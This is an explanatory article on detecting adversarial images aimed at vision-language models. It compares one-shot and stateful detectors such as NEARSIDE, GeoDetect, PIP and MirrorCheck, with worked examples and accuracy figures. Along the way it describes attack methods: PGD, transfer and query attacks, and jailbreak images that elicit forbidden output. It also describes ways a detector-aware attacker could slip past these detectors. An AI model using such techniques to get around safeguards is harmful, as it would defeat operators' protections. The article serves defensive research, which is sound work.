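# Detecting adversarial inputs to vision-language models: one-shot and stateful detection

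## What is the difference between one-shot and stateful detection?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a picture matches a caption, while others answer questions about the picture in ordinary sentences. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines both kinds as functions that map visual and textual inputs to text, scores or structured predictions. Both kinds share a weakness with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker can make the network give a wrong or unwanted output by changing the picture's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image.

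A detector is meant to recognise adversarial images, or attempts to make them, so that the model's operator can refuse the input. A one-shot detector, also called stateless, decides from the current input alone. A stateful detector compares the current query with stored records of earlier queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the stateful approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They pointed out that earlier work had treated a defence as a function of one example at a time, although a company that hosts a model remotely receives every query and can keep a log. Their detector, like most stateful detectors since, protected an image classifier.

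Suppose a company offers a VLM through a web interface. One attacker uploads a single adversarial image that he made in advance on his own computer. Another uploads several thousand near-copies of one photograph, each with slightly different pixels, and studies the model's answers. In the first case, the company's only evidence is the image's pixels and the model's reaction to them. In the second, the pattern across the uploads is also evidence, even if no single image looks odd.

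### How a vision-language model processes an image

The matching kind of VLM takes its name from CLIP, a model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false pairings. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion false pairings. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the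 picture's. The classes can therefore change without retraining. CLIP matched the accuracy of an older classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of that classifier's 1.28 million training images.

In the usual generative VLM, a vision encoder extracts a sequence of vectors from the image, a projector maps them into the space in which a large language model represents words, and the language model reads them together with the user's text (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). In Google's Gemma 3 models, the encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, computes a vector for each, and averages neighbouring vectors to produce the 256 "visual tokens" that enter the prompt (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the language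 model in Qwen 2.5 VL receives patch vectors just as it receives word vectors, and the vision encoder begins its training with a CLIP-style objective. The language model therefore receives images in the same way as it receives instructions, and the encoder that processes those images may closely resemble CLIP's.

### What makes an image adversarial

Let x be a clean image, q the accompanying text, and F the model. An image x' is an adversarial version of x if

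‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε and F(x', q) ≠ F(x, q).

The bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the budget, the largest size the definition allows. Several measures are in use. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L₂ norm is the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, and the L₀ norm is the number of values that differ.

Very small perturbation budgets can be enough to sharply reduce a model's accuracy. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports tests of an undefended CLIP model with an L∞ budget of 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of pet photographs and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101, a collection of general objects, so the damage varies with the task even at a fixed budget.

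"A changed output" is a clear condition for a classifier but too loose for a generative model, because two captions can differ in wording and agree in substance. Attack papers therefore define the attack by an objective to optimise, and Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) list the common ones in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. To get any wrong class or caption, the attacker looks for the change that moves the output as far as possible from the correct answer. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker moves the output as close as possible to that text. To get a harmful answer that the model's safety training would normally prevent, the attacker maximises the probability that forbidden content appears in the reply. This last attack is a jailbreak, and it can succeed even when the model describes the picture accurately.

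The bound on ‖x' − x‖ excludes some images that also mislead VLMs, such as those with a conspicuous printed patch or instructions written into the scene. Jain and colleagues count these as attacks too. A detector's score on small perturbations is no evidence of how it would handle these attacks.

### What the attacker can access

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction to move each pixel value to bring the output closer to the attacker's goal. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, takes a small step in that direction, brings the image back within the budget if the step exceeded it, and repeats. The attacker does all of this on their own machine, so the company in the example would receive only the final image.

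In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the target's weights and runs the same procedure on another model, the surrogate. The attack relies on the observation that images that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task. Jain and colleagues cite a case in which researchers optimised images against surrogate vision encoders and then got wrong descriptions from Google's Bard chatbot. Chen and colleagues call these attacks "zero-query", though some attackers first query the target to collect training data for the surrogate. In the intermediate grey-box setting, the attacker knows one component, such as a publicly available vision encoder, and nothing about the rest.

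A query attacker works by sending images to the live service. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack on an image classifier as a sequence of images x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, where x₀ is the source photograph and n is between a thousand and a million. The attack succeeds if xₙ lies within ε of x₀ and receives the label the attacker wanted. The attacker can't see the model's gradient, so he estimates it by adding a little random noise to the current image many times and noting how the answer changes. He then alters the image slightly in the direction this suggests and repeats the process. The images resemble one another because both the noise and the alterations are small.

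How many queries this takes depends on what the service returns. A score-returning service gives a number for every class, and even a slight change to the pixels shifts those numbers, so the attacker learns something about the slope from each answer. A label-only service returns only the winning class, so the attacker learns something only when the label flips. The attacker has to either work close to the boundary between two classes or estimate the missing score by sending many noisy copies of one image and counting how often each label comes back. One label-only attack that Chen and colleagues tested sent 50 copies by default for every score it estimated. A CLIP-style service that publishes its similarities is a score-returning service. A generative VLM that replies in plain text is closer to label-only, although a sentence usually reveals more than a label.

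"Black-box" usually covers both transfer and query attacks, so calling an attack black-box does not establish whether it leaves a trail of queries to detect. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box, and 9 a mix of levels.

### The two detectors as functions

A one-shot detector is a function of the current image x (and, if the designer wishes, the accompanying text):

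g(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ η, and 0 otherwise.

Here s is a suspicion score, η is a threshold, and an output of 1 means an alarm. The score can come from the pixels, the model's confidence or its internal vectors. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) computes 43 measurements, most of them from a CLIP-style model's similarity scores between the image and a bank of general captions, and trains a small network to turn them into a score. That detector stores statistics of clean training images, but it is still one-shot because those statistics are fixed before the service opens and users' queries don't change them. A one-shot detector has no memory of earlier queries, but it can use any amount of computation on the current one.

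One-shot detection can involve several runs of the model, although the name suggests only one. The full detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far sends four versions of each image through the encoder, the original and three slightly transformed copies, and measures how much the encoder's responses change. It is still one-shot because all four versions come from the image under examination. Their reduced detector uses only the original and needs one encoder pass. A single-pass detector is a stricter kind of one-shot detector that uses only the forward pass the model makes anyway.

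A stateful detector has a second argument, the query history H:

g(xₜ, Hₜ) = 1 if d(E(xₜ), Hₜ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The subscript t numbers the queries in order of arrival. E condenses an image into a compact record. Some designs do this with a similarity encoder, a network that maps similar-looking images to nearby vectors. The function d measures how far the new record is from those in the history, and τ is the threshold. After each decision, the detector adds E(xₜ) to the history Hₜ to form Hₜ₊₁. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes existing designs for classifiers in similar terms and finds that they differ mainly in the choice of E. In many of them, d is the distance to the closest stored record, but Chen and colleagues use the average distance to the 50 closest.

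Because the detector also takes the history H as input, its verdict on an image depends on the queries that came before. The same photograph can pass at first and raise an alarm after a hundred near-copies. The detector can never raise an alarm when the history is empty. The verdict also depends on whose queries H contains. Chen and colleagues keep a separate history for each account, whereas Li and colleagues compare each query with those of the whole service, since an attacker may control many accounts. Storage is finite, so the operator must eventually delete old records.

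In the running example, a stateful detector lets the finished adversarial image through because the history contains nothing similar. Only s(x) can detect it. With the near-copies, a stateful detector that looks for the closest record can raise an alarm at the second upload, while one that averages over 50 neighbours needs about fifty uploads. A one-shot detector examines each copy separately. Many of the copies are part of an attack but are not adversarial images under the definition above, because they carry a little random noise and the model still answers correctly.

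### Measuring a detector

Because of those harmless-looking copies, papers on the two kinds of detector measure success differently. A one-shot detector should catch adversarial images, while a stateful detector should catch either the queries that belong to an attack or the attack as a whole. The invented counts below describe a one-shot detector tested on 100 adversarial and 100 clean images, and a stateful detector tested on query attacks that start from four photographs.

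| Measure | Invented counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | One-shot detector flags 80 of 100 adversarial images | 80% |
| False-positive rate, per query | One-shot detector flags 5 of 100 clean images | 5% |
| ROC-AUC | Adversarial image has the higher score in 9,300 of 10,000 adversarial–clean pairs | 93% |
| Queries to first detection | First alarms come at queries 2, 3, 3 and 52 | Mean 15, median 3 |
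| Query coverage | Stateful detector flags 3,600 of 4,000 attack queries | 90% |
| Attack success rate | Attacker obtains a working image for 1 of 4 photographs | 25% |

The true-positive and false-positive rates depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers η, the one-shot detector might catch 95 adversarial images instead of 80 and flag 20 clean ones instead of 5. Raising τ also increases both rates for a stateful detector. ROC-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, with 50% as chance. A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still miss many adversarial inputs when it has to run at a low false-positive rate. One cut-down version of the detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far reached a ROC-AUC of 94.7% against PGD images on a CLIP-style model, but caught only 74.1% of them when the threshold allowed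 5% false positives.

With a stateful detector, an early alarm may not stop an attack, because an attacker whose account is closed can open another and continue. Li and colleagues therefore report coverage, the share of an attack's queries that the detector flags. If the service refuses every flagged query, high coverage leaves the attacker with few answers. Chen and colleagues cancel the account at each alarm and count alarms per successful attack, which gives the number of accounts the attacker must buy. In their first test, the standard attacks all eventually succeeded, after hundreds or thousands of alarms. Attack success rate thus depends on the detector, on how the operator responds, and on whether the attacker knows about the detector and tries to avoid it. Researchers call an evaluation with such an attacker detector-aware or adaptive.

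False-positive rates need a unit, such as per query, per account or per class. Hooda and colleagues instead analyze the probability that two unrelated natural images fall within a distance τ of each other. A stateful detector compares each live query with every record in the history, so the risk of a false alarm per query is higher than that probability. If one unrelated pair in a million matched by accident, and the matches were independent, a harmless query checked against 100,000 records would raise an alarm nearly 10% of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that harmless queries are sometimes similar to each other, which an estimate based on unrelated images would not account for.

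## How does a one-shot detector judge a single image?

A one-shot detector raises an alarm when the suspicion score s(x) of the current image reaches a threshold η. To be useful, the score must differ between clean and adversarial images. A small perturbation is hard to detect in the pixels, but the attack succeeds only if it causes a large change later, in the model's internal vectors or output. The detectors described here compute their scores from those later stages. NEARSIDE uses the hidden states of a generative VLM, GAD-VLP and GeoDetect use the positions of embeddings, and a detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far uses similarities to general captions. PIP uses attention weights, and MirrorCheck uses the caption the model writes.

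The detectors also differ in how many forward passes (runs of an input through the network) they need. A CLIP-style model classifies an image with one pass through its image encoder, because the operator can compute the caption vectors in advance. A generative VLM makes one pass over the image and the user's text together, then a smaller pass for each further token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. If a detector can compute its score from the first pass, the operator can refuse the input before the model writes anything.

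### NEARSIDE: one direction in the hidden states

In each layer, a language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token of its prompt. The last prompt token's hidden state at the last layer reflects the whole prompt, including the image, and the model uses it to produce the first word of its reply. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this vector to detect jailbreak images.

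Huang and colleagues based NEARSIDE on steering vectors in text-only language models. To find a steering vector for truthfulness, for example, researchers run a model on pairs of prompts that ask the same question, one worded to encourage truthful answers and the other to discourage them. They average the differences between the paired hidden states, and adding this average to the model's activations makes its answers more truthful. Huang and colleagues argue that an adversarial image also changes the model's behaviour, from harmless to harmful, so the same averaging should yield an "attacking direction". NEARSIDE measures how far a new input already lies along that direction, without adding anything to the activations.

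Huang and colleagues built the pairs from photographs in the COCO collection. They altered each photograph with 5,000 steps of PGD, within an L∞ budget of 32/255, to make a chosen harmful reply more probable. They then gave the model both versions with the same query, and kept the pair only if two other models, a specialised classifier and GPT-4o mini, both judged the reply to the original harmless and the reply to the altered version harmful. The training set for each of the two VLMs they studied, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, has 500 pairs.

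Let bᵢ be the hidden state for the clean member of pair i, aᵢ the hidden state for the adversarial member, and n the number of pairs. Training consists of three calculations:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

u = D / ‖D‖₂

t = (1/2n) Σᵢ (aᵢ · u + bᵢ · u)

D is the mean difference over the pairs. The two inputs in a pair have the same query and photographs that look nearly alike, so the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the averaging reduces what is specific to a single pair. The vector u is D scaled to length 1, and the threshold t is the average projection of all the training vectors on u. A new input with hidden state E gets the score s = E · u, and the detector raises an alarm if s > t.

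Real hidden states have thousands of components. The invented vectors below have three.

| Pair | Clean (b) | Adversarial (a) | Difference (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (4, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 4, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Mean | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 2) |

The mean difference D is (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the unit vector u is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Projecting the clean vectors onto u gives 2.00, 1.67 and 1.33, with a mean of 1.67. The adversarial vectors give 5.67, 5.00 and 3.33, with a mean of 4.67. The threshold t is halfway between the two means, at 3.17.

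Suppose a new input has hidden state (3, 0, 3). Its projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 3)/3 = 4.00, which exceeds the threshold of 3.17, so the detector raises an alarm. Another input, with hidden state (0, 5, 1), has a projection of (0 + 5 + 2)/3 = 2.33 and passes.

The input that passed is farther from the clean mean (4.12) than the input that raised the alarm (3.00). But most of the passing input's displacement is at right angles to u, so it doesn't change the projection. With the threshold at the midpoint, the rule is equivalent to checking which of the two training means is nearer, so it can miss an attack that moves hidden states away from the clean mean in a new direction.

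It is also unclear what the direction represents. Huang and colleagues kept only adversarial images that led to harmful replies and clean images that led to harmless ones in the training set, so the direction could represent tampering with the image, an approaching harmful reply, or both. Altered images that failed to jailbreak the model would help distinguish these possibilities, but the training set contains none.

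The midpoint threshold is also a weakness. On one LLaVA test set, the projections of clean and adversarial images remained well separated but had shifted relative to the training data. Huang and colleagues report that a threshold of −13 would have caught about twice as many adversarial images there as the trained threshold did. They found that value from the test results, which an operator wouldn't have in advance.

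An attacking direction learned on one VLM can also be converted for use on another. Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 harmless image-query pairs through both models and compressed each model's hidden states to 2,048 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. They then fitted a matrix W that maps the source model's compressed vectors onto the target model's, and used it to convert the attacking direction and the threshold. The target model's operator then needs to run only harmless inputs through it, but someone must still have produced adversarial examples for the source model.

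NEARSIDE needs one forward pass and no generated reply. It uses a hidden state that a generative VLM already computes before producing its first word, so an operator who controls the serving software can read it without an extra pass.

### GAD-VLP and GeoDetect: distance from clean embeddings

The vector (0, 5, 1) passed NEARSIDE because the detector had learned only one direction. A geometric detector instead measures how unusual an embedding is compared with those of clean images, whichever direction it has moved in. *GAD-VLP* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2025) applies four such measures to the encoders of vision-language models: nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four and adds a theoretical argument for why they should work.

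GeoDetect covers two kinds of encoder model. CLIP is an "aligned" model, with separate image and text encoders. ALBEF is a "fused" model, which adds a multimodal encoder to combine the image and text vectors into one. The detector can use the image embedding or, in a fused model, the multimodal embedding. In the formulas below, z is the embedding being tested, and z₁, …, zₙ are clean reference embeddings. rⱼ is the distance from z to its j-th nearest reference, and r_max is the largest of the k nearest distances.

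| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) | (1/k) Σⱼ rⱼ | Average distance to the k closest clean embeddings |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)) | Distance from the clean mean μ, adjusted for the clean covariance Σ |
| Kernel density estimation (KDE) | (1/n) Σⱼ K(z − zⱼ) | How densely clean embeddings surround z |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | −1 / [(1/k) Σⱼ ln(rⱼ / r_max)] | How quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance |

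The k-NN score reverses NEARSIDE's ranking in the invented example. With the three clean vectors as references and k = 2, the input (3, 0, 3) has its nearest neighbours at distances 2.24 and 3.32, so its score is their average, 2.78. The input (0, 5, 1) has neighbours at 3.00 and 4.58, so it scores 3.79. A threshold of 3.5 would flag only (0, 5, 1), which NEARSIDE did not flag.

Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between the axes. An embedding 3 units from the mean along the first axis scores only 0.3, since many clean images lie that far out, while one 3 units from the mean along the second axis scores 3. The Euclidean distance is the same in both cases.

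KDE places a smooth bump, the kernel K, on every clean embedding and averages the bumps' heights at z. A suspicious embedding should have a low density but a high k-NN or Mahalanobis score. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give the same rule for all three scores, which is to raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold. For KDE, that rule makes sense only if the sign of the score is reversed.

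LID uses the relative distances to a point's neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around it. Doubling the search radius captures four times as many points if they are spread evenly over a flat sheet, and eight times as many if they fill a three-dimensional cloud. The more dimensions the data fill, the larger the share of neighbours near the outer edge. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1.4, while neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. Doubling every distance leaves both values unchanged. GeoDetect computes LID at several layers of the image encoder, adds the value for the multimodal encoder if there is one, and passes these values to a logistic regression. The other three scores use only the encoder's output and a threshold.

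The theoretical argument starts from the observation that embeddings in these models are strongly anisotropic, meaning they spread out along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues checked this with several measures. One of them, effective rank, estimates how many dimensions the data use, and it was lower for the vision-language models than for a ResNet-50 image classifier. The researchers argue that attacks push embeddings into the directions that clean images leave nearly empty, so an adversarial embedding lies farther, on average, from a random clean embedding than the original did.

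Expanding the squared distance shows what such a claim requires. Let the attack move an embedding from z to z + δ, let z_u be the embedding of an unrelated clean image, and let μ be the clean mean. Then

E‖z + δ − z_u‖² = E‖z − z_u‖² + E‖δ‖² + 2E[δ · (z − μ)].

The term E‖δ‖² is always positive. The last term is negative if the attack tends to pull embeddings towards the clean mean, and a strong enough pull would cancel the increase from the first term. An attacker who knows of the detector can try to cause this. The result also holds only on average over many images, so even without such an attacker, some adversarial embeddings will score lower than some clean ones.

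Computing the scores requires only clean reference images. But in the set-up of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, the defender also generates as many adversarial images as clean ones and uses part of them to choose the threshold or train the logistic regression. For a single distance score, an operator could set the threshold from clean images alone, for example at the value that 95% of them stay below. The LID classifier needs both clean and adversarial examples.

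GeoDetect needs one encoder pass per query, since the operator can store the reference embeddings. These come from the operator's own clean data and never include users' queries, so the detector is one-shot. It flags an image whose embedding is too far from the stored vectors, whereas a stateful detector flags one whose embedding is too close to its own stored vectors.

### Response profiles: 43 measurements from 70 captions

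A still simpler score uses the model's confidence. A CLIP-style classifier gives each candidate caption a similarity score ℓᵢ, which the softmax function turns into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T),

where T is a constant that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The largest pᵢ is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and a low value suggests that the model is unsure. The weakness is that an attacker can aim for a confident mistake. Some attacks have a setting for this, which requires the wrong class to win by a margin.

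Vashagh and Razavi-Far reasoned that an attack on the class scores might also disturb the model's responses to captions unrelated to the classes. They use 70 general prompts in seven categories (animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant). The text encoder turns each prompt into a unit vector in advance. For each image, the detector takes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and every prompt vector, which gives a list of 70 numbers, s₁ to s₇₀. The detector computes everything else from this list and the embeddings.

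The largest group of features, 28 in all, summarises the seven categories. The detector scales the whole list of similarities to length 1, then computes four statistics for each category: the sum of the positive similarities, the mean, the standard deviation and the maximum. Two more features, entropy and margin, describe how the positive sums divide among the categories. Entropy is high when the shares are nearly equal, and the margin is the gap between the largest share and the next. In a worked example on a small CIFAR-10 photograph, Vashagh and Razavi-Far obtained a margin of 0.012 and an entropy of 1.923, close to the maximum of ln 7 (about 1.946) for seven categories. The categories received almost equal shares, so the detector has to rely on small differences between them.

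Eight features depend on which prompts resemble each other. The detector links each prompt to its nearest neighbours among the text vectors to form a graph. The "graph energy" is the sum of Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all linked pairs, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link and sᵢ is the image's score on prompt i. Suppose prompts about a dog and a puppy are linked with weight 1. If a clean photograph scores 0.25 and 0.24 on them, the pair adds 0.0001 to the energy. If an attack lowers the puppy score to 0.15, the pair adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. Another four features compute the same sum over each prompt's own links, then record the maximum, mean and variance of these sums and the average of the largest ones. This helps to distinguish one odd prompt from a disturbance across the whole graph.

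The other three graph features come from smoothing. At each step, the detector replaces a prompt's score with 85% of its current value plus 15% of the average over its neighbours. It then measures how far the list of scores has moved, the cosine similarity between the old and new lists, and the entropy across categories. The list changes little if related prompts already have similar scores.

Two residual features apply the Mahalanobis formula to the prompt scores within the image's two strongest categories, using means and covariances from clean training images. Two stability features measure how much the image embedding and the list of scores change when the detector slightly shifts the image, blurs it or alters its contrast. The last of the 43 features is the length of the image embedding. Vashagh and Razavi-Far define that embedding as already having length 1, so this feature would be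 the same for every image and carry no information.

The detector then centres each feature on its clean-image mean and divides by the standard deviation. A small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units turns the result into one score. Training uses labelled clean and adversarial images and doesn't change the VLM. The loss function penalises wrong classifications and adds a small penalty when an adversarial image doesn't score higher than a clean one by at least a set margin.

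This detector depends more on adversarial examples than a k-NN score does. The operator of a k-NN detector uses them, at most, to set one threshold, whereas this network learns from them how to weigh every feature. In their main test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector for each kind of attack. They also trained one on PGD images alone and tested it on other attacks, which is closer to the situation of an operator who can't predict which attacks will be used.

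Only the two stability features need the altered copies of the image, so leaving them out reduces the four encoder passes to one.

### PIP: attention during an unrelated question

When a language model processes a token, it combines information from earlier tokens, and attention weights set how much each one contributes. Each layer has several "attention heads", which compute separate sets of these weights in parallel. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *PIP* that the weights on the image tokens follow a regular pattern when a VLM answers a yes/no question about a clean picture, and that adversarial pictures disturb this pattern.

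They began with InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, a generative VLM that condenses each image into 32 tokens. They asked it 1,000 yes/no questions, 1,000 counting questions and 1,000 other questions, each with an image, and plotted the attention in one middle layer. The attention pattern varied least between images for the yes/no questions. They then picked a random yes/no question, "Is there a clock?", and asked it about 1,000 clean images and their adversarial versions. The attention weights on certain image tokens, especially the 27th and 28th, differed visibly between the two sets.

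PIP turns this into a detector as follows:

1. The operator runs the VLM on the user's image with the question "Is there a clock?" in place of the user's own text.
2. As the model produces the first word of its answer, the detector records the attention on each of the 32 image tokens, in each of 32 layers and each of 32 heads.
3. For each layer and image token, the detector keeps the largest weight among the heads. This reduces 32,768 numbers to 1,024.
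4. A linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), computes s = w · v + c from the list v of 1,024 values and raises an alarm if s is positive.

The detector discards the answer, so it doesn't matter whether the picture contains a clock. Because the question is the same for every image, differences in attention come from the picture and not from what the user asked.

The weights w and the constant c come from training on 5,000 clean COCO images and 5,000 adversarial versions, which Zhang and colleagues made with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Like NEARSIDE, PIP separates clean from adversarial images with a flat boundary in a space of internal values. NEARSIDE sets the boundary's orientation by subtracting two means, while PIP's SVM finds the boundary that separates the training examples with the widest margin. To test how simple the difference between clean and adversarial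 images was, Zhang and colleagues also trained a decision tree limited to two successive comparisons. It classified nearly nine in ten images correctly on an evenly mixed test set, so a few attention values are enough to classify most of those images.

The trained classifier works only for the VLM that produced its training data. A model with 40 layers produces a longer list than one with 32, and the patterns also differ, so Zhang and colleagues trained a new SVM for every VLM. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues say PIP works only on architectures with explicit cross-attention, in which one part of a network attends to the output of another. This seems too strict, because in the Vicuna-based models PIP uses ordinary self-attention inside the language model. But all the models Zhang and colleagues tested belong to the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP families, which condense the picture into the same small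 number of tokens. Their results don't show whether the pattern appears in a VLM that passes hundreds of image tokens to its language model.

The detector needs one extra inference per image, since the model must process the picture again with the probe question. To reduce false alarms, Zhang and colleagues also tried three probe questions, each with its own SVM, and required two or all three to agree. The added questions were "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?". Three probes require three extra inferences, but an operator can avoid most of them by using the added questions only for images that the original question has flagged.

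### MirrorCheck: drawing the caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) needs only the text the model returns, whereas NEARSIDE and PIP need access to the model's internals. MirrorCheck generates an image from that text and compares it with the input image. If an attack has made a VLM describe a photograph of a cat as a bus, the generated image will show a bus and won't match the photograph.

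For an input image x and user prompt q, the detector computes

c = F(x, q), x_gen = G(c), S = cos(I(x), I(x_gen)).

F is the VLM, c is its caption, and G is a text-to-image model, which was a version of Stable Diffusion in most of the tests. I is an image encoder such as CLIP's, and S is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and generated images. The detector raises an alarm if S falls below a threshold τ.

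A more direct check would compare the caption with the original image, which a CLIP-style model can do without generating a new image. Fares and colleagues rejected this because earlier research had found that such models often treat a sentence as a bag of words and fail to capture who does what to whom, or where things are. They also avoided comparing images pixel by pixel, because two pictures of a cat on a sofa can differ in nearly every pixel and still match the same caption.

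The encoder I is a possible weak point. Many attacks work by moving an image's embedding in a CLIP-style encoder, and if the detector uses the same encoder, it may also mistake the adversarial image for the attacker's target. Fares and colleagues therefore average S over several encoders. For each query, a "stochastic" version also picks a text-to-image model and a set of encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights, so that an attacker can't prepare an image against one fixed detector.

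The randomness makes the threshold harder to set. With a single randomly selected encoder on LLaVA, the average similarity at one noise level was 0.680 for clean images and 0.539 for attacked images. At another noise level, the averages were 0.823 and 0.724. No single value of τ can separate the averages at both levels, because attacked images at the second scored higher on average than clean images at the first. Fares and colleagues recommend calibrating τ for the generators and encoders in use. The gap between clean and attacked images also depends on the VLM. At the lower noise level, a transfer attack reduced the average similarity from 0.729 to 0.504 on BLIP-2, but only from 0.651 to 0.568 on MiniGPT-4.

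Fares and colleagues describe MirrorCheck as requiring no training, and all its networks are pretrained. However, choosing the threshold τ requires both adversarial and clean images, because they compute the true-positive and false-positive rates at many thresholds and pick the one where the difference is largest.

The method also depends on an informative caption. A reply of "yes" or "three" gives a text-to-image model almost nothing to draw, so an operator whose users ask such questions would have to request a separate description, which requires another inference. The detector would also miss a jailbreak image that the model still describes correctly, because there would be no mismatch.

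MirrorCheck uses the most computation of the five. After the VLM writes its caption, the text-to-image model refines a noisy picture in 50 steps. Each encoder then processes two images, so five encoders require ten passes.

### Which detectors need no additional pass

NEARSIDE needs only one pass on a generative VLM if the operator takes the hidden state from the pass that processes the user's request. On a CLIP-style model, MSP and GeoDetect's output-based scores also need only one pass, because classification already produces the similarities and the embedding. LID also uses the intermediate layers, which the same pass computes.

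The reduced response-profile detector also qualifies, since it uses one encoder pass and a prompt bank prepared in advance. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed both, it took about twice as long per image as the k-NN score because its features require extra calculations. The full response-profile detector, PIP and MirrorCheck all run a network again on an altered image, a new question or a generated picture.

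| Detector | Signal | Access to model internals | Need for adversarial examples | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEARSIDE | Projection of the last hidden state on a learned direction | Hidden states of the language model | Yes, 500 pairs for each VLM | One, before any reply |
| GAD-VLP and GeoDetect | Distance, density or local dimensionality relative to clean embeddings | Encoder embeddings, plus intermediate layers for LID | Yes for the LID classifier; for the other scores, only to set the threshold as GeoDetect does | One encoder pass |
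| Response profile | 43 features, mostly from similarities to 70 prompts | Image and text embeddings | Yes, to train the classifier | Four encoder passes, or one without the stability features |
| PIP | Attention on image tokens during an unrelated yes/no question | Attention weights in every layer | Yes, 5,000 alongside 5,000 clean images | One extra inference per probe question |
| MirrorCheck | Similarity between the image and a picture drawn from its caption | None, only the output text | Only to set the threshold | One caption, one 50-step image generation and two passes per encoder |

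## How accurate are one-shot detectors on attacks they were not trained on?

The tests of all five detectors described above used adversarial examples to train a classifier or choose a threshold. Their measured accuracy therefore depends on how closely the test attacks resemble those examples. In a matched test, the same attack method produces the training and test images. In an unseen-attack test, the test attacks differ from the training attacks, for example in method or perturbation size. In a detector-aware test, the attacker also tries to avoid the detector. Scores are generally highest in matched tests and lowest in detector-aware tests, which few researchers have run on VLMs.

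### Matched attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector on CLIP-style models with three different image encoders: two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt. The images came from CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which are collections of small photographs with 10, 10 and 200 classes. They used five white-box attacks:

- PGD, with an L∞ budget of about 10/255 (8/255 on STL-10)
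- MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that adds momentum to the steps
- CW, which looks for a small overall change that makes a wrong class win by a margin
- Flow, which warps the picture by moving pixels slightly
- AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a separate detector for each of the 45 combinations of dataset, encoder and attack. ROC-AUC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95%. It exceeded 95% in 41 cases, and the other four all involved Tiny-ImageNet and ViT-B/32.

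A detector with a high ROC-AUC still misses some attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B/16, the full detector had a ROC-AUC of 98.7% against PGD and caught 92.9% of the adversarial images at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images. A version without the stability features, which needs only one encoder pass, caught 86.6%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the model's confidence (MSP) as a detector. It scored as low as 58.3%, against CW on STL-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, it scored higher than the trained detector in 6 of 15 cases, so the detector's 43 features don't always improve on a single number that the model already computes.

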